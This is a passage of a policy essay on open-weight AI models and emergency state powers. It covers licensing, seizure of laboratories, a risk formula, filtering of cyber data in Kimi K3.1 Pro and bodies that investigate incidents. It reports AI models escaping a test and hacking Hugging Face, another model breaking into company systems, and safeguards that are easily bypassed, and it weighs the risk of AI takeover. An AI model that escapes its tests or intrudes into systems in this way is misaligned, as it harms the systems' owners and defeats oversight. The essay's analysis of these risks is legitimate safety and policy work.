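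Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also expect courts to protect a model's algorithms as speech, but not its weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it an open question whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections in case they are.

Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on sharing weights could violate the rights of people who want to use the model, much as a ban on selling a video game would violate the rights of people who want to play it. He thinks this matters little in practice, because most people use closed models or run models in the cloud. This argument will not satisfy activists who run models on their own laptops for privacy.

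Whether a restriction is legal also depends on its form. Mark and Scher think that a licensing agency for new models could survive in court even if weights count as speech, as long as developers can contest its decisions. An order forbidding researchers to publish their findings would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

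Even a successful order may not hold for long. In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to obtain an injunction that stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. A government that asked a judge to suppress a model with thousands of downloads would face this problem from the start, because copies would already be public.

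### From voluntary review to binding orders

The mildest form of state control over AI is a voluntary review, like the one in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and may help the government choose those partners.

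Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or publishing a model. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, described the letter as the licensing system that the order had disclaimed, with even less process. The two documents do not strictly conflict, because the disclaimer covers only one section of the order and does not limit the department's export powers. But a company deciding whether to volunteer for review would almost certainly have seen that the government could still require a licence.

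The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but the review programme apparently exempts open ones, as MacCarthy (2026) reported in August in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against proposed restrictions on Chinese models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open models but thinks the exemption makes no sense. During safety testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and the programme would apparently let it do so without review.

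The exemption is also odd because a review before release is the last chance to stop an open-weight model, which was not the case for Fable 5. Anyone can strip out an open-weight model's safeguards after release, which is a reason to test the model without them, though it is usually offered as a reason to skip the test.

MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail the review, and compares the ban with gun control, which works even though some criminals keep their guns. He would enforce it through hosting sites and cloud companies, and require models to pass the review before entering the American market. That could keep a failed Chinese model out of most American businesses, but Moonshot or DeepSeek could still publish it for everyone else. MacCarthy therefore hopes for an agreement with China, limited to shared dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

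On 29 September, companies signed another voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Several of these companies publish open-weight models, so the accord may influence how they prepare those models for release, but none of the six is a Chinese developer.

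Contracts give the government more control than a review does, because a large customer can insist on its own terms. But a supplier can refuse those terms, as the February dispute showed, and the government then has to go without or try to compel the supplier.

In July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would give the Department of Homeland Security a standing power to order leading companies to slow or shut down models the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to build the technical means to carry out these orders. If the bill covered published weights, a leading company could comply only by not publishing them, because no company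 can switch off weights that are already public.

An order under a law like this would be more predictable than the June letter, and Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. Whoever held office could also issue such an order on the first day of a crisis, without stretching the meaning of an export rule.

### Seizure and state ownership

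On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He cited no statute authorizing the seizure and relied on his general powers as president. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Truman returned the mills, and the strike went ahead.

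Courts now usually judge such claims by the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Under that test, the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Truman was in the weakest position because, by 1952, Congress had already considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labour disputes.

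Without a new law, a president would probably have weak legal grounds for seizing an AI laboratory. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. A surviving provision of the old military draft law allows the president to take over a plant that refuses certain military orders. That provision might cover an AI company that refused such an order, but not one just because a terrorist had used its published model.

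Congress could pass a law authorising seizure, and it has nationalized a whole technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a government commission ownership of the country's facilities for producing fissile material, and private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. The Fifth Amendment would still require the government to pay for what it took. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, more than half of the annual American defence budget.

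Running the laboratory would be harder than buying it. Truman's commerce secretary asked the steel companies' presidents to keep managing the mills for the government, and the mills kept producing steel. An AI laboratory depends far more than a steel mill on a small number of researchers, who can resign and would have plenty of offers. Many are foreign citizens. Rozenshtein notes that even a control on the weights alone could shut foreign employees out of the work, including people Anthropic would need to fix the problems that worried the government.

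AI laboratories rent much of their computing power from other companies, so a government that seized one would have to take over those contracts or seize the data centres too. It would also have to decide whether to keep serving hundreds of millions of customers, whose payments help fund the research. Poor management would reduce a laboratory's value faster than a steel mill's, because the best model in the world can fall behind within months.

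If the attackers had used a Chinese open-weight model, the president would also be unable to seize the laboratory that developed it. The government might still want to seize American laboratories to get the strongest defensive tools for itself, or to make sure that no American company published anything similar.

Some people expect or favour nationalization for reasons unrelated to an emergency. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028, mainly to stay ahead of China and keep the results from its spies. Governments also buy shares in companies for industrial or financial reasons. The United States took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and officials were discussing stakes in AI laboratories in June 2026. Such stakes could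 make a later nationalization easier.

### China, Britain and the European Union

China also turned to export controls, publishing draft controls on AI hacking tools in October 2026. These would apply to a type of product, whereas the American letter in June named two models from one company. Any such rule is hard to apply to a general-purpose model that can write both a tax program and an attack on a power station. If a rule treated that model as a hacking tool, publishing its weights online would amount to exporting it, and much of China's open-weight industry would need permission to continue.

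Chinese officials have less need for emergency law. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their models and pass security assessments, and a 2017 law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. Officials could probably get a company to stop publishing weights without declaring an emergency.

Britain has broader emergency powers than the United States, but they expire much sooner. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make regulations with almost the force of an act of Parliament if an emergency is happening or about to happen, existing law might not be enough, and the need is urgent. They can requisition or confiscate property, which could include a data centre, with or without compensation. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case,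 though ministers can make new ones. The government did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it relied on public health law and a new act.

The European Union cannot declare an emergency of this kind, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. However, its AI Act gives the European Commission power over general-purpose models, including open-weight ones. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a developer that refuses. If the weights had already been published, the developer could delete its own copy but not the copies that others had downloaded.

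## Whether wider release raises or lowers the risk of concentrated power

Wide release makes AI harder for a government to control, because a government can give orders to an AI company far more easily than it can retrieve files that people have already downloaded. But misuse could still lead to centralized control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how governments trying to prevent bioterrorism might surveil people intensely and keep AI in the hands of a trusted minority. This could become an "overcorrection" that leads to a totalitarian regime, which AI would then make very hard to remove. Özcan and colleagues claim more narrowly that one major misuse could turn public opinion against open release and end it altogether.

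The claim that diffusion defeats itself needs four premises:

1. Wide release makes a misuse crisis more likely.
2. Lasting concentration of power is much more likely after a crisis than without one.
3. Restricting release would not concentrate power by a similar amount.
4. Models that people already have would do little to stop a government from taking new powers or keeping them.

Each premise is a matter of degree, and someone can accept all four in a weak form without accepting the conclusion.

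### Does wide release make a crisis more likely?

Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. New dangerous abilities therefore tend to appear in closed models first, and the first crisis could involve one. Open models also help defenders, as one did after the Hugging Face breach. If the United States stopped its companies from publishing weights, Chinese companies could continue.

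These points weaken the premise but don't refute it, because nobody can recall published copies or keep their safeguards in place. Wide release probably makes a crisis more likely, but nobody has a good estimate of by how much.

### Would a crisis concentrate power for good?

In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander predicted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that a very small AI-assisted attack would provoke a very strong reaction. He argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but loves reacting to them, often too strongly. Most bioterrorists are ineffective, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. Alexander reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expects that someone will then kill two people with anthrax instead of one, and that the government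 will "go into panic mode and ban everything".

Alexander finds this reassuring because, if a small attack will cause a ban before a large one can happen, people worried about AI need not spend political capital on a ban now. But he recognises that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack may not come in time to serve as a warning.

Alexander may also be too confident that panic would lead to a ban. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the government tightened the rules for laboratories without closing them. Tech Against Terrorism has already counted more than 70 deaths in AI-assisted plots and attacks, and no general ban has followed. Even a ban would not necessarily amount to emergency centralization. The greater danger comes if officials then search for the copies that people already have, a step Alexander does not discuss.

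Many emergencies end without lasting damage to civil liberties, so even a real crisis would have a good chance of leading to a limited response.

### Howard's case against restriction

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, rejects the premise that restriction leaves the distribution of power unchanged. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for developers of the most capable models.

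Howard starts from the fact that these models are general-purpose tools, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that such a tool will never cause harm. The only sure way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep the public from using the full model and offer a narrow service such as ChatGPT instead. But the people who keep the full model can study it, retrain it and use it to build the next one, so their advantage grows. Everyone else who wants power then tries to get a full model too. They may train one, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million, steal one, or seek a senior position in a company or government department that has one. A licensing board that decided who could build the technology might become the most powerful group in the world.

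Howard also argues that enforcing the restriction would require surveillance. He wrote that in 2023 the world used more computing capacity for games than for AI, and that gamers could pool their machines over the internet to train a model. To stop them, a government would have to monitor personal computers. In his account, the restriction itself would lead to mass surveillance, even without an attack.

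Howard would regulate dangerous uses instead. Governments would protect sensitive sites such as chemical laboratories, and anyone connecting AI to them would have to disclose it. He thinks officials are prone to what sociologists call "elite panic", the assumption that ordinary people will behave badly in a disaster and that someone must therefore control them.

Howard's argument works best against a ban on possessing powerful models, and is much weaker against a rule for the few developers that can afford to train the leading ones. A government could make Meta test a model before publishing it, and would not have to inspect anyone's games console to do so. Howard also wrote that developing a model cannot cause harm, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Howard could call that test a form of use, but rules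 on use would then have to cover what happens inside laboratories, which is close to the regulation he opposes.

His worry about concentrated power is harder to dismiss. In July 2026 the Stimson Center argued that efforts to keep dangerous models from bad actors were concentrating power in a few Silicon Valley companies, while Washington and the industry underfunded lasting defences against cyberattacks. Georgetown University's CSET, a technology policy centre, says open models may make concentrated power in the AI industry less likely or less extensive. On reliability, an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published argues that dependence on a few closed systems creates single points of failure. Many of the signatories would profit from cheap open models, but the shutdown of Fable 5 in June supports their point.

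The delay between closed and open models limits how much wider release can protect against concentrated power. Alexander estimates the delay at about six months and treats it as a safety margin, but it would also give whoever controls the best closed system a six-month head start. If the delay grows, open release becomes safer but less useful as a check on power.

### Could people use their own models to resist?

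A newspaper, university or state government running an open-weight model on its own servers would not have lost access in June the way Anthropic's customers did. After a crisis, it could still use AI to search leaked documents, prepare lawsuits and check official claims.

But the government could download the same models, and it has far more data, computers and police. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance. Protesters gain much less from this, because they have no national camera network or telephone records to analyse.

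*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) raises a more serious problem. Governments have always needed soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. AI could take over much of their work, and a sufficiently advanced state might predict unrest and suppress it before it had any effect. Giving every citizen a language model would not replace the soldiers' ability to refuse. Surveillance could also protect a democracy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that it might expose a group plotting a coup, though presumably not if the plotters ran the surveillance.

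Private models would probably help most in the first weeks of an emergency, while courts, newspapers and opposition parties still function. Even then, organisation may matter more than technology. Howard quotes the writer Rebecca Solnit on the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, which turned people against the one-party system and helped to revive civil society. People organised without AI, and the crisis weakened the government's hold on power.

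### A simple formula

Let *c* be the chance of a misuse crisis within some period, such as the next ten years. Let *q* be the chance that a crisis leads to lasting concentration of power, and *b* the chance that power becomes concentrated without a crisis. The total chance is:

c × q + (1 − c) × b

The numbers below are invented. In this example, wide release makes a crisis three times as likely but halves the chance that power becomes concentrated without one.

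| Policy | c | q | b | With a crisis | Without a crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 9% | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Restriction | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 3% | 9% | 12% |

The estimated risk is half a percentage point lower under restriction, a difference that means almost nothing with inputs this uncertain. The formula can be rearranged as b + c × (q − b), where b is the starting risk and the second term is the risk added by the possibility of a crisis. The totals are close because restriction has a higher starting risk than wide release (10 per cent against 5), but the possibility of a crisis adds less to it (2 points against 7.5).

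Changing one number is often enough to reverse the ranking:

| Change | Wide release | Restriction | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 12% | Restriction |
| b under restriction is 0.11 | 12.5% | 12.9% | Wide release |
| b under wide release is 0.04 | 11.8% | 12% | Wide release |
| c under wide release is 0.2 | 10% | 12% | Wide release |
| q under wide release is 0.4 | 15.5% | 12% | Restriction |
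| q under restriction is 0.4 | 12.5% | 13% | Wide release |

Nobody can estimate *b* to within one percentage point, so the formula cannot settle the question, but it does show which disagreements matter. Two people could agree about terrorism and still favour opposite policies because only one of them thinks a few AI companies will dominate the economy anyway.

There are good reasons for *q* to differ between the policies, but some suggest it would be higher under wide release and others suggest it would be lower. After wide release, officials may turn to surveillance, which would raise *q*, but businesses that depend on open models would lobby against harsh measures, which would lower it. Under restriction, a government could take control of most capable AI by giving orders to three or four companies. That might require no surveillance, but it could leave the president with much more power.

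The result also depends on what counts as concentration. Howard fears companies as well as governments, while someone who worries only about the state would use a smaller *b* for restriction. If *b* were 0.06, the total for restriction would be 8.4 per cent, well below the figure for wide release. Some of the disagreement over open weights is probably about whether the US government or the technology industry is the greater threat. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that neither concentrated nor widely diffused AI is "automatically safe", because much depends on whether people can challenge decisions and hold those in power to account.

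A government can also choose a policy between these two. Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which developers may publish a model only after showing that it is safe enough, with stricter conditions for more capable models. If this reduced *c* to 0.15 and raised *b* only to 0.06, the total would be 9.6 per cent, lower than for either policy in the first table. But those numbers are realistic only if a few dangerous models cause most of the crisis risk while the others provide most of the protection. If only models close to the frontier can act as a check on powerful institutions, a tiered policy would hold back the models that provide the protection.

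### Greenblatt's verdict depends on the model

Ryan Greenblatt made a similar comparison in 2025, though he worried most about AI systems escaping human control. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, he judged that publishing models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would probably do more good than harm, even though he expected it to cause many deaths.

Open weights let researchers outside the companies retrain a model, study its internal workings and examine it without its safeguards. They also make more people aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thought both effects would reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which he put at roughly 30 per cent. He thought public awareness would also make it harder for a group of people to stage a coup with AI. His argument supports a lower *b* in the formula under wide release.

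Apart from their effect on these larger risks, he thought such releases would be harmful, causing $100 billion to $1 trillion in damage a year. He would not campaign for them, and he thought it would be aggressive for a company to decide alone to make one. If AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models, much of the benefit of publishing the weights would disappear.

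One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, companies could preserve most of the research benefit by releasing only the smaller models, which are less dangerous. Greenblatt expected researchers to use somewhat larger models over time. Another reader suggested that COVID had made society more reactive, and that a surge in bioterrorism might damage society's judgment at a critical time. Greenblatt's estimate doesn't explicitly include this political harm, which would appear in *c* and *q* in the formula.

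Greenblatt expected to oppose open release of more capable models, such as those that can speed up progress in AI algorithms to about 1.5 times its normal rate, copy themselves and survive without human help, or significantly speed up research on new biological weapons. His favourable view of open release may therefore not apply for long. Uren expects that open-weight models will fairly soon be capable of the kind of hacking that OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

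### What happened in 2026

Events in 2026 are only a partial test, but they show that open weights are not necessary to trigger government control. The June order was against two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it knew of no harmful result from a bypass of Fable's safeguards. Soon afterwards OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6, another closed model, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. The Hugging Face breach, which prompted the kill switch bill, also involved closed models, as FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026) reported.

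Officials were much more lenient with open models than with closed ones. The White House's framework apparently exempts open models from review, and it expressly does not restrict them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The system is nominally voluntary for closed models, but Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes it as licensing in practice.

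No misuse crisis took place in 2026, so these events are evidence about *b*, not *q*. They suggest that control can grow without a crisis, even when the models are closed. They are weak evidence of lasting concentration of power, because the government lifted its controls on Fable 5 within weeks.

Open weights could still broaden the response to a crisis, because officials who could not switch a model off would have to find out who was running it. In a joint report published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widespread in the American economy and that much of their use was "hard to track". The report groups some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". It compares the models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American networks before the US government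 acted and took years and billions of dollars to remove.

Keeping a list of the software that agencies and companies use is ordinary administration. But if an attack happened, officials could use an existing list to start searching for users.

Controls on closed models can also increase the use of open ones. Customers became more interested in open models after the June shutdown, because nobody could take those away. On OpenRouter, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June. The June order came too late to explain most of that fall, and lower prices probably played a large part. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects that governments, including China's, may also want to restrict the most capable open models.

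### Exploiting a crisis or inventing one

The argument so far assumes that a crisis makes a government want new powers, but officials may already want them and be waiting for an opportunity. Parts of the Trump administration had previously tried to impose what amounted to bans on foreign open models. They revived the idea in July 2026 when Kimi K3 appeared, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Kimi K3 was a good, cheap Chinese model that had not been used in an attack. The Axios article also noted that a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic.

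One source close to the administration claimed that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobbied every three to five months for a ban on open models. *Responsibility follows control* reports that Amodei denies wanting a ban but supports mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Kimi K3 turned out to be a poor pretext for emergency powers. The administration soon defended open-weight models, while accusing Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, of copying Anthropic's technology (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). In August, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* said that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such. By mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist and was relying on narrower measures such as bans on official purchases (Zhou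 (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A deadly attack would be a much stronger pretext, so preventing one would still make it harder for officials to get the powers they want.

A government can also invent a pretext. In August 1939 the SS staged an attack on a German radio station at Gleiwitz, and Hitler used this and similar incidents to justify invading Poland. Open weights would make it easier to stage an AI attack, because an agency could run a published model on a seized computer and leave a convincing log. With a closed model, the developer's records might contradict the official story, if the company was willing to risk releasing them. But a government prepared to fake an attack could fake one that didn't involve AI, so restricting open models would be a weak defence.

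### Would the same argument ban cars and encryption?

Almost any widely held technology can help someone commit an atrocity, and an atrocity can lead to emergency powers. If that were enough to justify restricting a technology, it would also justify restricting cars, encryption and the internet. *What am I missing re open source LLMs?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what makes language models different.

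The lorry attack in Nice shows what is wrong with the general version of the argument. France extended its state of emergency, but nobody seriously proposed to ban lorries. Banning them in advance would have been far too expensive, and terrorists could have used guns or bombs instead. Guns are a closer comparison. Americans own hundreds of millions of them, and decades of mass shootings have not led to emergency rule. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, Australia banned many semi-automatic weapons through ordinary legislation.

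MacCarthy compares a ban on dangerous open models with gun control, and adds that governments also forbid copyright infringement and child pornography even though some people break those laws. Banning a dangerous model could make it harder to find, but not for someone who had already saved a copy.

The argument justifies restricting a technology only if the technology makes large attacks considerably more likely, there is no easier way to prevent them, and the restriction reduces freedom less than the emergency it is meant to avert. Current AI models do not clearly meet these conditions. According to *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, society has time to act if a dangerous process takes weeks and needs visible materials. Mass surveillance starts to look necessary only if a small group can complete such a process quickly with ordinary resources, which the post describes as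 very unlikely in the near term. Malicious software, which needs no special materials, is an exception.

More capable models would increase the danger, but they would also make restriction more dangerous. The Forum post argues that the more powerful language models are, the more oppressive a ban on open ones would be, and the harder people would fight to control whoever enforced it. Restriction is therefore easiest to defend for models that could cause a crisis but would not give their owners much power over everyone else. One example might be an open-weight model that was very good at hacking but ordinary at everything else. Control by three companies and a licensing board would be much harder to defend for a model that could do most people's jobs.

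## How an emergency response could be kept limited

Restricting the release of open-weight models is one way to keep an attack from leading to lasting emergency powers. Governments can also make attacks harder to carry out, identify their causes faster, and limit the powers they take afterwards. Much of this work has to happen before a crisis, and people who disagree about open weights can still agree on a good deal of it.

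### Making attacks harder

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Greenblatt expected that better screening would remove most of the biological risk posed by models able to help amateurs.

Screening has often been much weaker than that. With the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported that AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins could get past screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. Suppliers can evidently fix gaps once they learn of them, but a plotter will look for a supplier that has not installed the fix or does not screen at all.

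Cyber defence often fails for mundane reasons, such as software fixes that nobody installed. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 spread with a hacking tool that had leaked from the NSA, and nobody could recall the leaked file. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but the attack still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England. Every infected organisation had been running Windows without the fix or in a version Microsoft no longer supported. Britain responded by spending more on hospital cybersecurity and did not use emergency powers. AI now helps defenders find flaws much faster, but that protects a hospital only if it installs the fixes.

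### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of cyber data

A developer can also test a model before release and use the results to decide whether to publish the weights. In July 2026 the British institute, UK AISI, and its American counterpart ran only selected tests on Kimi K3 before its release because of how Moonshot hosted the model, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. UK AISI planned its broader tests for after the release, too late to affect Moonshot's decision but still useful for warning defenders.

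Moonshot took more care with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The company said it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general coding skills. It did not want its open releases to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", it said in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Anyone can now download the weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face.

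Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have gained about 57 percentage points over K3, and the removal reduced that gain by only a sixth. The model Moonshot published was therefore still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

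As of early December 2026, no independent test appears to have measured the effect of the removal. Outsiders can test the released model, but to isolate the effect they would also need the version without the removal, which Moonshot does not seem to have published. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model refuses almost all direct requests for help with attacks but that users can easily get around its refusals. That makes the removal more important, because users who get around the refusals still cannot get help that the model lacks the skill to give.

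Research on smaller models suggests that leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better than trying to remove the knowledge afterwards. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters was ten times more resistant to malicious retraining than models with the best safeguards added later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by suppressing medical knowledge, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while training a one-billion-parameter model. Restoring that knowledge took more than 20 times as much retraining text as it did after filtering alone.

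These results may not carry over to Kimi. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, so the cuts could not undo whatever K3 had already learned. Hacking is also close to ordinary programming, and a model good at finding and fixing bugs already has much of the skill needed to exploit them.

Filtering has weaknesses of its own. In the experiments of *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), rescaling some of a filtered model's internal numbers left its behaviour unchanged but helped it relearn the missing material. After the same short retraining, its accuracy was 69.3 per cent with the rescaling and 58.5 per cent without it. An unfiltered model's accuracy was 68.9 per cent. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from how the numbers are arranged rather than from missing knowledge.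 Filtering is also the usual safeguard for open models that work with DNA and proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes its resistance to tampering in such models as untested and sets out to measure it.

Moonshot's standard, a promise not to extend the frontier, has another problem that better filtering would not solve. It allows a developer to publish any model no more dangerous than those that already exist, so the limit rises whenever a less careful competitor releases a more dangerous one. A fixed limit, such as not releasing models that would substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, would not rise this way, but it would risk putting the developer at a disadvantage, since competitors might ignore it.

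### An investigator with no power to regulate

If an attack happens, the speed and quality of the investigation will influence whom the public blames. Leicht and others suggest a body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. The board can demand evidence. It publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but cannot order anyone to adopt them. The law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to hide what went wrong.

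Such a body would gain no new powers by exaggerating AI's role in an attack, whereas an intelligence agency that both investigates the attack and proposes the response might. Leicht would prefer to give the NTSB's powers to outside organisations. He mainly wants to ensure that the intelligence agencies are not the only ones who know what happened. He also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, including those whose work involves both AI companies and the defence establishment.

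The United States has already tried a similar board for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022. In 2024 the board published a harsh report on Microsoft's security, though it could not compel anyone to give evidence. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. A bipartisan bill would create a review board for both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A board created by law is harder to abolish than one set up by executive order, but a law does not guarantee independence. The NTSB was created by law, and President Trump dismissed its vice-chairman in May 2025.

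Speed is a more basic difficulty. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB published its preliminary findings 41 days later and its final recommendations after about a year. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act within 45 days of the September 2001 attacks. On that timetable, lawmakers would have received the preliminary findings a few days before they voted and the final recommendations many months afterward. An investigator of AI incidents would have to publish early and state clearly what it did not yet know.

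Governments can also ignore good findings. In August 2026, six months after the NTSB's final recommendations, *After deadly DCA crash, changes have been slow to come, official says* (The Washington Post, 2026) reported little progress. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) describes lawmakers still working that November on a bill to address 50 of the recommendations. They had agreed on equipment for civilian aircraft but not for military ones, although the helicopter in the collision had not been broadcasting its location, for security reasons. An AI investigator would probably meet the same obstacle whenever an incident involved a model that the military or intelligence agencies used.

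A model on a laptop has no equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. But if investigators can identify the open-weight model an attacker used, they can run an exact copy and test how much it helps people who know roughly what the attacker knew. With a closed model, they would depend on the developer to preserve the old version and let them use it.

### Agreed criteria for escalating an incident

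Governments could also decide in advance which incidents deserve a serious response. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a sequence of eight criteria, drawing on regulation as of April 2026 and on rules from health, finance and aviation. The sequence leads to one of three results: "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer support, and "discard" if no international response is needed.

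When the criteria were applied to ten incidents, five were classified as "escalate", including a cyber-espionage campaign in which hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude. Two were classified as "alert" and three as "discard".

One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. The police stopped it, nobody confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. The case therefore failed the first criterion, which requires AI to have been a cause. This requirement is a useful restraint on officials who want to blame AI before they have evidence. But if investigators had found that a model helped with the poison, a later criterion would have required immediate escalation, even though nobody was hurt.

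With an open-weight model, investigators may never establish that fact. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign only because the hackers were using its service. Gomez and colleagues allow for different levels of confidence about AI's role, but criteria that start with causation will still tend to miss attacks that use open models and catch those that use closed ones.

Gomez and colleagues worry mainly about missing serious incidents. They criticise California's SB 53 because the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only after it has led to death, injury or property damage. By contrast, a country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. They also want officials to assess small incidents together when they have the same cause, as European financial regulators do.

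Pooling would give earlier warning, but it could also add to panic. A minister could add up thirty minor plots and present them as one national emergency. The criteria guard against this only if everyone accepts them beforehand and an independent body applies them. Even then, assessors might disagree. The researchers made all the judgments on the ten cases themselves and acknowledge that others might have decided differently.

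### Ackerman's emergency constitution

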